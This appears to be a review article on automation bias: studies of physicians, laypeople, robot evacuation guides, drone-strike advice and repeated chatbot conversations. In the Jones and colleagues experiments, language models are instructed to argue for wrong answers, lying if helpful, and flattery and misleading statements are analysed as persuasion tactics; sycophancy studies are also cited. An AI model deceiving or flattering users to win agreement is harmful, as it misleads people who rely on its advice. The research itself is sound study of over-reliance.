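*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

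Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The errors therefore did not noticeably discourage physicians from using it, perhaps because the physicians did not recognize them.

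Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores in the trial, but the trial does not show that trust was the reason. It also does not show that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and physicians without it might have done worse. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

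Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If special faith in AI were the main cause of over-reliance, the advice labelled as AI should have reduced accuracy more. Physicians may instead be responding to a plausible diagnosis from any source that seems competent.

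*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested warnings meant to reduce over-reliance. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on medical tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

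The physicians thus did better when they had a second opinion on each answer. The warnings may have led them to adjust their trust to each case, or may only have identified which answers were likely to be wrong. The physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure helped.

### Patients and community health workers

Patients have much less medical knowledge to check advice against. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that laypeople have no training in interpreting symptoms, weighing competing diagnoses or judging whether an AI's output is reliable for their case.

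In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how laypeople judge AI answers to medical questions. They took patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 laypeople read a selection of the doctors' answers and the AI's more and less accurate answers.

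When participants did not know the source, they rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about equally inclined to follow either. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand (4.56 out of 5 for the less accurate ones, against 4.32 for the doctors'), so they may have taken clear writing as a sign of good medical advice.

The less accurate answers were not all plainly wrong, because an answer could be included if most of the physicians had rated it "maybe". Participants also reported what they would do about someone else's complaint, which is weaker evidence than what patients do about their own. But the results show that people can report high trust in poor medical advice without special faith in AI, since the participants did not know that an AI had written it.

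People with less formal training than doctors can reject errors in familiar situations. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested ASHAs, India's community health workers. In clear-cut scenarios, their odds of following correct advice were nearly four times their odds of following wrong advice. One worker said she "would catch" a wrong instruction "and not follow it". With a chatbot called Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of wrong ones, apparently because its interface slowed them down.

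Errors can also reduce adoption, at least when users notice them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment with medical and gardening questions, participants' average willingness to use a chatbot again was 3.58 after right answers and 1.76 after wrong ones.

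## Robot and drone advice in simulated danger

In the experiments described so far, participants who followed wrong advice risked little more than some points or a few pence. A more literal test of people's willingness to be vulnerable is whether they will walk into danger on a machine's advice. Researchers at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) have built such a test in virtual reality, where a robot leads people towards a fire or a gunman. They have also run experiments in which a robot advises participants on whether to fire a missile, a decision that puts other people at risk.

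### Following a robot towards a fire or a gunman

In the virtual-reality study, about 300 students toured a building with a guide robot that twice went the wrong way and admitted its mistakes. A fire or a shooting then began, and the robot told them to follow it. Hong (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* ("Three in five ignored the exit at a robot's word and headed into the flames") that 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot switched off instead, every participant fled or hid at once.

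The robot's guidance therefore seems to have caused nearly all the dangerous choices, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants would probably have made many of their errors even without the chatbot.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the simulation, which had only the shooting.

1. A physical robot explains the task, which is supposedly to evaluate new campus buildings. Participants put on a headset and find themselves in a virtual copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place.
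2. In the first building, the robot gives a short tour, reminds participants that they can go anywhere, and follows them while they explore for two minutes. They then rate from 1 to 7 how likable, intelligent and alive it seems, and lead it out by any exit they choose.
3. In the second building, the robot gets lost twice. Participants rate it again.
4. A few seconds later they hear gunshots and see someone shot. The robot first has them hide, then tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, away from closer exits through which other people have escaped.
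5. Back in the laboratory, participants rate the robot once more and report how willing they would be to trust it in future.

One group meets a humanoid robot, another meets a less human-looking one, and in a third the robot announces the emergency and powers down. For the 2026 study, the researchers also had participants smell smoke from a device around the neck and feel hot air from a heater during the simulated fire. They copied the real laboratory down to a red stapler on the desk.

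Holbrook and colleagues measure "overtrust" by how far people follow the robot's bad recommendations, which is a measure of reliance. The ratings are the part of the study that could show whether trust predicts reliance.

### What predicted following

Students who liked robots more were more likely to follow one into danger. Someone can like a robot without trusting it to know the way out, but liking and trust may be hard to separate in practice. In the drone experiments described below, people who found a robot likable also tended to find it intelligent.

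The robot's appearance made a large difference. Among students with a humanoid robot, 69% followed it, compared with 49% of those with the other robot. The overall figure of 59% is halfway between these, so the two groups were probably about the same size. If each had about 100 students, the true difference could plausibly be from 7 to 33 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to stay with others, which becomes dangerous when people see a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. If they are right, people followed the robot partly because of something like a belief in its benevolence. But a humanoid may also have seemed more competent, and the difference between 69% and 49% is compatible with either explanation.

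The three groups in the 2023 design cannot show whether the robot's earlier mistakes affected how many people followed it, because every participant with a guide saw it get lost. Following might have been even more common without the mistakes. Admitting them may also have helped the robot's reputation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people found a robot that reacted emotionally to its own error more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made none. In conversation, however, errors by an expressive humanoid make people more suspicious, according to *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026).

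### Random advice on drone strikes

In two preregistered experiments, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had participants fly a simulated military drone over 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or allies and how confident they were.

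A robot then gave its own view, and participants chose again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it did not process the images. It agreed with each person's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was right, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

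| | Experiment 1: 135 students | Experiment 2: 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Switched identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

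On the images where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. The robot disagreed on only half of the 12 images, so overall accuracy fell by about half as much. It dropped to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, where the online participants did little better than chance.

UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reports that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. In the paper, two-thirds is the share of disagreements in which participants changed their minds, so a typical participant did so on about four of the six images where the robot disagreed.

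If first answers in Experiment 1 were as accurate as usual where the robot disagreed, the percentages imply that participants gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore had some ability to tell when the robot was wrong. The dermatologists who saw an AI's ratings of skin lesions gave up only 14% of their right answers, but they could keep looking at the lesion, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of a symbol.

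By the same calculation, participants in Experiment 2 changed about 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed, which would mean its advice was more persuasive when it was wrong. This conflicts with the paper's regression, in which participants kept right answers more often than wrong ones in both experiments. Either their first answers were unusually accurate on the images where the robot disagreed, or one of the published percentages is somewhat inaccurate.

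Participants were less willing to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than the other way round. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back.

Many of the people who changed their answer because of the robot were not convinced. In Experiment 1, their confidence averaged 49% in their first answer and 48% in their final one. People who kept their first answer had started out more confident, at 66%, but their confidence fell by about 9 points.

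Holbrook and colleagues think participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but that clue was weak. If their errors were unrelated, someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an excellent robot that is right 90% of the time on about four images in 12. This robot disagreed on six, a difference few people could have noticed without feedback.

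### Perceived intelligence and human likeness

Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more. When it disagreed with them, each standard deviation of perceived intelligence multiplied their odds of switching by about 1.7 in Experiment 1 and 1.9 in Experiment 2. In Experiment 2, participants also rated how well they and the robot could do the task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favour switched more often.

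These are beliefs about competence, so the results support functionality trust as a predictor of accepting wrong advice. Unlike in Spillner and colleagues' study, chance agreement with the AI cannot explain the link, because the robot agreed with everyone's first answers equally often. But participants rated the robot's intelligence only after the last image, so deferring to it several times may have led them to rate it as more intelligent.

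Human likeness mattered much less than in the evacuation study. In Experiment 1, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected onto a wall. Experiment 2 compared three virtual robots.

| Robot in Experiment 2 | Switched when it disagreed | Rated human likeness (1 to 5) | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked and reacted | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
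| Machine with cameras that talked and reacted | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| The same machine, giving its views in a text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

Holbrook and colleagues report modestly greater trust in the humanoid than in the machine with the text box, but the difference is under 3 percentage points. With roughly 850 disagreements in each group, chance could easily produce this. Their significant result for identifications comes from a model that also includes the images on which the robot agreed. The talking machine did as well as the humanoid, so if anything increased trust, it was probably conversation rather than a human-looking body.

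The experiment was also a weak test of human likeness, because participants rated the humanoid as barely more human than the others. The effect of human likeness may also depend on the task. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a box with cameras looks well suited to classifying images. Leading someone out of a burning building is more social, and the fear involved may make a humanlike companion more attractive.

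### Trust in the robot or in the experimenter

Participants may follow a robot because they trust the people running the study. A student could reasonably assume that a university would not build a guide robot to lead people into a fire, or that the study requires her to follow it. Her behaviour would then be weak evidence of how she would treat a robot in a shopping centre.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) explains that participants learn beforehand that they can leave by any exit, at any time, without the robot. Free exploration of the first building is meant to reinforce this. The robot also tells them that its software is separate from the program that decides what will happen. Participants whose robot switched off clearly understood that they could escape or hide on their own.

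The difference between the two robots is stronger evidence. The same researchers supplied both, so trust in the researchers cannot easily explain why the share of people who followed the humanoid was 20 percentage points higher. That trust could still explain much of the 49% rate for the other robot.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants in the drone experiments who merely wanted to conform would have deferred to the robot regardless of how intelligent they thought it was. This is only a partial answer, because someone who assumes that researchers would provide a competent robot will both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. A better test would have the experimenter tell participants that an outside company had supplied the robot and that nobody had checked it.

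The objection also applies outside the laboratory. People who follow a robot in an airport probably assume that the airport has tested it. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook says he also wants to study whether people feel less responsible when a robot seems to be "in charge". Someone who feels less responsible may follow a robot without trusting it much.

### Whether simulated danger is a fair test

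Participants in these studies knew they could not be burned or shot. Someone in a headset may therefore follow the robot out of curiosity, as they might in a video game. Everyone in the group whose robot switched off fled or hid, which is some evidence against this, but fleeing or hiding from a gunman is also the obvious thing to do in a game.

In an earlier experiment, researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute had a physical robot guide people in a real building during a staged fire with smoke. Paul Robinette of the institute told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it, and three left by the marked emergency exit. The institute reports that people followed the robot even when its behaviour should not have inspired trust. These participants wore no headset, so they had less reason to think of a game, though they knew they were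 in a study.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling* compares simulated evacuations in virtual reality and in a matching physical building. In this preregistered study, people followed a robot to a room and began reading an article. When a fire alarm sounded, the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer ones they knew. Their choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were similar in both settings. Virtual reality therefore seems a good substitute for a staged physical emergency, but the study does not show that either predicts behaviour in a real fire.

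Real danger could also make people more likely to follow a robot's advice. In the Georgia Tech team's research, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot when there was no emergency, according to CBS News. The researchers thought participants in the simulated fire saw the robot as an authority. When it made obvious errors during the evacuation, people began to question its instructions, though some still obeyed. In the UC Merced study, the robot got lost before the emergency, when its mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

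Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the drone task feel serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing would not protect the innocent. Participants said they took the task seriously, but Experiment 2 included data only from those who said so. Their greater reluctance to switch to "enemy" than away from it is better evidence, because people who did not care would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of mistake differently.

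Participants faced no penalty for killing simulated civilians, and the online volunteers earned $4.50 whatever they did. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. They recommend repeating it with soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff, who might know better when to overrule a machine.

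## Repeated conversations with a chatbot that is always right or always wrong

Participants in the drone experiments never found out which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how good the robot was. People who use the same chatbot for months have more chances to judge it, and might come to trust it about as much as it deserves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants talked to the same adviser five times, and the researchers controlled how often it was right in the first four conversations.

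### Four conversations and a final question

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while in the canoe but only its own volume at the bottom. In a pilot study, 19% of people got this right. Average accuracy across all the questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

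Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer each time and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. They could talk for up to five minutes, but conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes.

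The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so no group had more reason to like it for agreeing.

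In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched. The advice was equally good in every group, so any difference between groups in how often people accepted it must have come from their experience in the first four conversations.

### Results with and without feedback

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about, with confidence averaging just over 20%. At the end, participants rated the adviser from 1 to 7.

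| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted its final answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Accepted its final answer, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| How often it was wrong (rating), with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong (rating), without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow its advice in real life (rating), with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
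| Would follow its advice in real life (rating), without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Students who received feedback accepted the final answer much less often from an adviser that had always been wrong than from one that had always been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Students were not paid for correct answers, so feedback can evidently have an effect without the payment that accompanied it in Shaw and Nave's third study.

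Even with feedback, 61% is a high rate of acceptance for an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four. Some of these students would have changed their answer anyway, because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(1 − confidence) / 2

The probability of switching by chance falls from one half for a student with no idea of the answer to zero for one who is certain. At a confidence of 21%, the formula gives about 40%, so the discredited adviser still persuaded about 20 more students in every 100 than chance would produce. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can choose the other answer, but few seem to have done so.

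A chatbot's good record also made students vulnerable to wrong answers. When a chatbot that had always been right argued for a false answer on the final question, 96% of students accepted it.

### Answers that participants were sure of

The first two experiments leave some doubt about the role of feedback. The researchers ran them at different times, and acceptance was already near 90% in every group without feedback, so a good record could hardly have raised it. In Experiment 3, they randomly decided which of 420 students got feedback. The final question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance.

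Half of the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint from an "experimental AI assistant" that named one answer as correct and gave no reasons.

| Switched from a right answer to the adviser's wrong one | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
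| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they were about three times as likely to give up a right answer if the adviser had a good record than if it had a bad one. When they received no feedback, they were slightly more likely to follow the adviser that had always been wrong, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The 46-percentage-point difference in conversations with feedback is good evidence that trust, at least trust based on competence, can cause over-reliance. Most of the studies described so far measured trust and looked for a correlation. Here the researchers randomly assigned people to receive different evidence about the adviser, then gave them all equally bad advice. They did not measure trust just before the final decision, so they cannot show that the evidence affected behaviour by changing trust.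 But in Experiment 1, students' ratings of whether they would follow the adviser in real life changed in the same direction as their behaviour.

The hints had no personality and offered no chance to build rapport, yet a good record also made participants more likely to accept them. Jones and colleagues think participants may simply have learned how well the adviser's answer predicted the correct one, as people learn whether dark clouds predict rain. This would be a very basic form of functionality trust. However, four wrong answers in a row may also have made the adviser seem dishonest, so the experiment does not completely separate competence from integrity.

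Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while hints persuaded 17%. Some of this gap may come from the word "experimental", which only the hint group saw, but the conversations also let the model give reasons and answer objections.

### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were U.S. adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers assigned them answers at random in the same way. The final question was again one that people had felt confident about, but this time the adviser was correct in about half of cases.

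Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The results below are for conversations that began with a disagreement.

| Share of people who accepted the adviser's answer | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 83% | 50% |
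| Final conversation, after being right four times | 90% | 51% |
| Final conversation, after being right twice | 55% | 45% |
| Final conversation, arguing for a true answer | 78% | 65% |
| Final conversation, arguing for a false answer | 63% | 33% |

A good record helped the language model a great deal but barely helped the human advisers. The human advisers knew no more about the questions than the people they were advising, and their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. For example, one argued that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People may have discounted the human advisers' successes as luck. They thought that advisers with perfect records, whether human or model, had seldom been wrong, but said they would be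 more likely to follow the model in real life (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the humans).

The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognized it as AI. About half of those who talked to a human also thought it was AI, but this belief made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded, so the content of the messages probably mattered more than any special trust in AI. Because the human advisers were uninformed strangers, the comparison does not show that people would prefer GPT-5's advice to a physicist's.

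### Whether trust is lost or earned

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". They had expected people to distrust the adviser at first and rely on it only after it had proved reliable. They use "trust" to mean how often people accept the adviser's answer, which is a measure of reliance.

The first half of this conclusion has strong support. In Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, when it had no track record. In Experiment 2, acceptance was high from the beginning and did not change over the five conversations. However, high initial acceptance in the laboratory may still reflect earlier experience. Most people who use a chatbot today have probably used one before, and may have learned to rely on it then.

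The evidence that a good record adds little is weaker. In Experiment 4, acceptance of the model's answers rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record, which was not a significant increase. But about 80% of the first-conversation answers in this comparison were true, compared with about half of the final answers, and true answers are easier to defend. To correct for this, the researchers ran a fairer comparison using only first conversations from the group whose model was right half the time. Acceptance then rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). In another version of the analysis, the increase was marginal.

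Experiment 3 also suggests that people can come to trust an adviser because of its record. Without feedback, 44% of students gave up a right answer on the model's advice. With feedback, this rose to 67% if the model had always been right and fell to 21% if it had always been wrong, so a good record raised over-reliance by as much as a bad record lowered it. However, feedback also showed all the students who received it that they had been wrong about two of the answers they felt surest of, which could have made them more open to advice in general. If so, the two changes don't exactly measure the effect of the model's record.

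People seem to trust a chatbot a lot from the start, and to trust it more if they see proof that it is right. On questions where they have little idea of the answer, acceptance starts so high that the increase is hard to detect.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

In Experiment 2, students who received no feedback still rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two. In the first four conversations, they also resisted false answers more than true ones. When the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet on the final question, they accepted both advisers' answers equally often.

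In Experiment 3, students without feedback whose adviser was always wrong rated it as more deceptive and less persuasive than students whose adviser was always right rated theirs. They still gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 48% of the time.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Both advisers agreed with a student twice and disagreed with her twice, so she could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. The researchers also point out that participants' behaviour may have influenced their ratings. A student who had rejected the adviser's answer twice would report that it was sometimes wrong, even if she felt no lasting distrust.

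Holland and colleagues' colour identification task produced the reverse pattern, so errors can evidently affect either measure without affecting the other. Jones and colleagues report ratings and acceptance mainly by group, so their results do not show whether the students who doubted the adviser were the ones who rejected its final answer.

Participants also could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or lying. In Experiment 1, those whose adviser was always wrong rated the chance that it had made errors or had incorrect information at 5.7 out of 7. They rated the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer, at 5.9. Confusing the two explanations matters because someone who thinks a lying chatbot is just bad at physics may still trust it on other subjects, where it could also lie.

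These participants were not necessarily naive, however, since they rated deception as quite likely (5.9 out of 7). They had read on the consent form that the study involved some deception, and the two questions allowed them to rate both explanations highly.

### True and false claims

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, people could resist bad advice without feedback. Jones and colleagues looked for this advantage by combining conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the model's answer was unrelated to its record. When people disagreed with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

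This advantage was larger for people who had been more confident in their first answer. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence helped people whose first answer was right much more than people whose first answer was wrong.

| Estimated chance of accepting the model's answer | 50% confident at first | 90% confident at first |
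|---|---|---|
| Person was right, model argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Person was wrong, model argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

Someone who is confident because she understands the problem can presumably find the flaw in a bad argument, while a good argument is harder to rebut for someone whose confidence is unfounded. The advantage did not appear with bare hints, which contained no argument to examine.

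Participants' confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them almost equally.

Part of the advantage of true claims may have come from GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoning a false answer when a participant challenged it. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations in which a model conceded, the overall advantage of true claims shrank to 81% against 73% and was no longer quite significant. GPT-5 never conceded in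 702 conversations, so people may not be able to count on this protection with newer models.

### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to label 3,563 conversations and examined which tactics accompanied successful persuasion. Flattery, meaning compliments on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, had the clearest association with success. In conversations that began with a disagreement, the odds that the language model succeeded were 1.8 times as high when it flattered the participant, after adjustment for the other tactics. Misleading statements were associated with odds about 1.6 times as high. Appeals to experts or institutions did not help, and on their own were associated with failure.

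This does not prove that flattery persuades, since the model may have praised people because they were already starting to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The odds of success were 2.5 times as high when that first message contained flattery. The participant's opening message can still reveal a willingness to agree that the labels don't capture, so a firm answer would require an experiment that assigns flattery at random.

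Flattery cannot explain most of the models' success. GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still highly persuasive.

Flattery might influence people by increasing their trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported more trust in the competence and moral character of a sycophantic model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. But flattery may fail when people notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), trust correlated positively with how excited a chatbot seemed (0.24 and 0.25 in two sets of ratings) and negatively with how obsequious it seemed (−0.26 and −0.34).

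People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. In the first three experiments combined, each standard deviation increase in the trait reduced the chance of accepting the adviser's answer by about 4 percentage points. The effect may be too small to see reliably in a single experiment, which could explain why Shaw and Nave's first study did not clearly show it. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting persuasion.

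### How far the results apply

The questions were unusually hard, and this makes deferring to the adviser more reasonable than it looks. Suppose someone who is right 55% of the time, about the rate for participants' most confident answers, disagrees with an adviser that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the adviser is right is

(0.45 × 0.90) / (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10) = 88%

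So she should usually switch. The students in Experiment 3 did badly by switching because the researchers had picked, for each student, a question the student had answered correctly and had made the adviser argue against that answer.

As with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, a few errors may not outweigh months of ordinary use. A person might already have checked ten chatbot answers and found nine right. If the adviser then makes four errors in a row and she counts them together with her earlier experience, the combined record is nine right out of 14, or 64%. If she had checked 100 answers and found 90 right, the same four errors would lower the record only to 87%. A person who treats all chatbots as much the same could therefore keep relying on this one for some time without ignoring the feedback.

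Ordinary chatbots do not usually have instructions to defend a false answer by any means. Such instructions probably made the adviser harder to argue with than a chatbot that simply made a mistake. They may also have made some of its errors easier to spot, since models arguing for a false answer made false statements in 94% of conversations. An error in an otherwise sound explanation might fool more people.

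Only the first three experiments included groups without feedback, and their participants were students at one American university. It is therefore unclear whether other adults would also fail to distinguish good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Participants had no money at stake. The feedback was immediate and always correct, whereas a person who follows bad career advice may blame the job market for the result. Even prompt feedback has limits, since the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

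### A warning to be sceptical

If feedback is unavailable, a simple alternative is to warn people that the AI can be wrong, as many chatbots do in small print. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning on 131 people who classified 216 images. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types using rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

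The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%. All participants read beforehand that the AI was very good but could make errors. Half also read that human intuition is useful for detecting errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| Advice accepted | With the warning | Without the warning |
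|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 85% | 86% |
| Wrong advice | 44% | 46% |

The warning had almost no effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. On a more sensitive measure that accounted for how well each person did alone, people who saw the warning gained slightly less from correct advice. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout. Their own participants read the warning once and then had to remember it for more than 200 images.

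The paper gives conflicting accounts of how trust changed when the advice got worse. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, but its results and discussion sections report the opposite. In Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, Peters also says that people trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and that their trust did not fully recover afterwards. A fall in trust is much more plausible, and the abstract is probably wrong. However, the positive coefficient in the published regression table fits the abstract better, unless the researchers coded the ratings in reverse.

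Even if trust fell and stayed lower, people classified the images with the AI as well after the bad period as before it, and better than they had alone. Similarly, in the experiments without feedback by Jones and colleagues, participants' ratings reflected some of the errors but their reliance did not change.

Differences between people fit better with the idea that trust leads to reliance. People with higher average trust accepted more advice (a correlation of 0.37). They gained more from right advice (0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). But accepting the advice could also have raised their trust.

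### When the error comes

The effect of an error on trust may depend on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI's classifications of 14 images. Participants imagined they were looking for security threats for the military or protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Depending on the group, the AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image. This error was severe or minor, and came first, last or somewhere in between. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

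Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Some participants who saw the mistake first said they regained confidence as the AI got the remaining images right.

The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military scenario. This is only weak evidence that timing matters more when the stakes are high. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the scenario, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08), though timing and severity each still had an effect.

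Freel and colleagues measured only the trust people reported immediately afterwards, so the effect of a late mistake might fade, and it might not change whether people follow the AI's advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) did measure use, and found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

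The timing of errors may also have affected the ratings in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In Experiment 1, the adviser that had been right four times was wrong on the final question for more than half of the students. They learned this just before rating the adviser, so their average rating of 4.1 for following its advice in real life may understate the trust they felt a few minutes earlier, when 95% of them accepted its answer.

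## Experiments that change how caring or honest the AI seems

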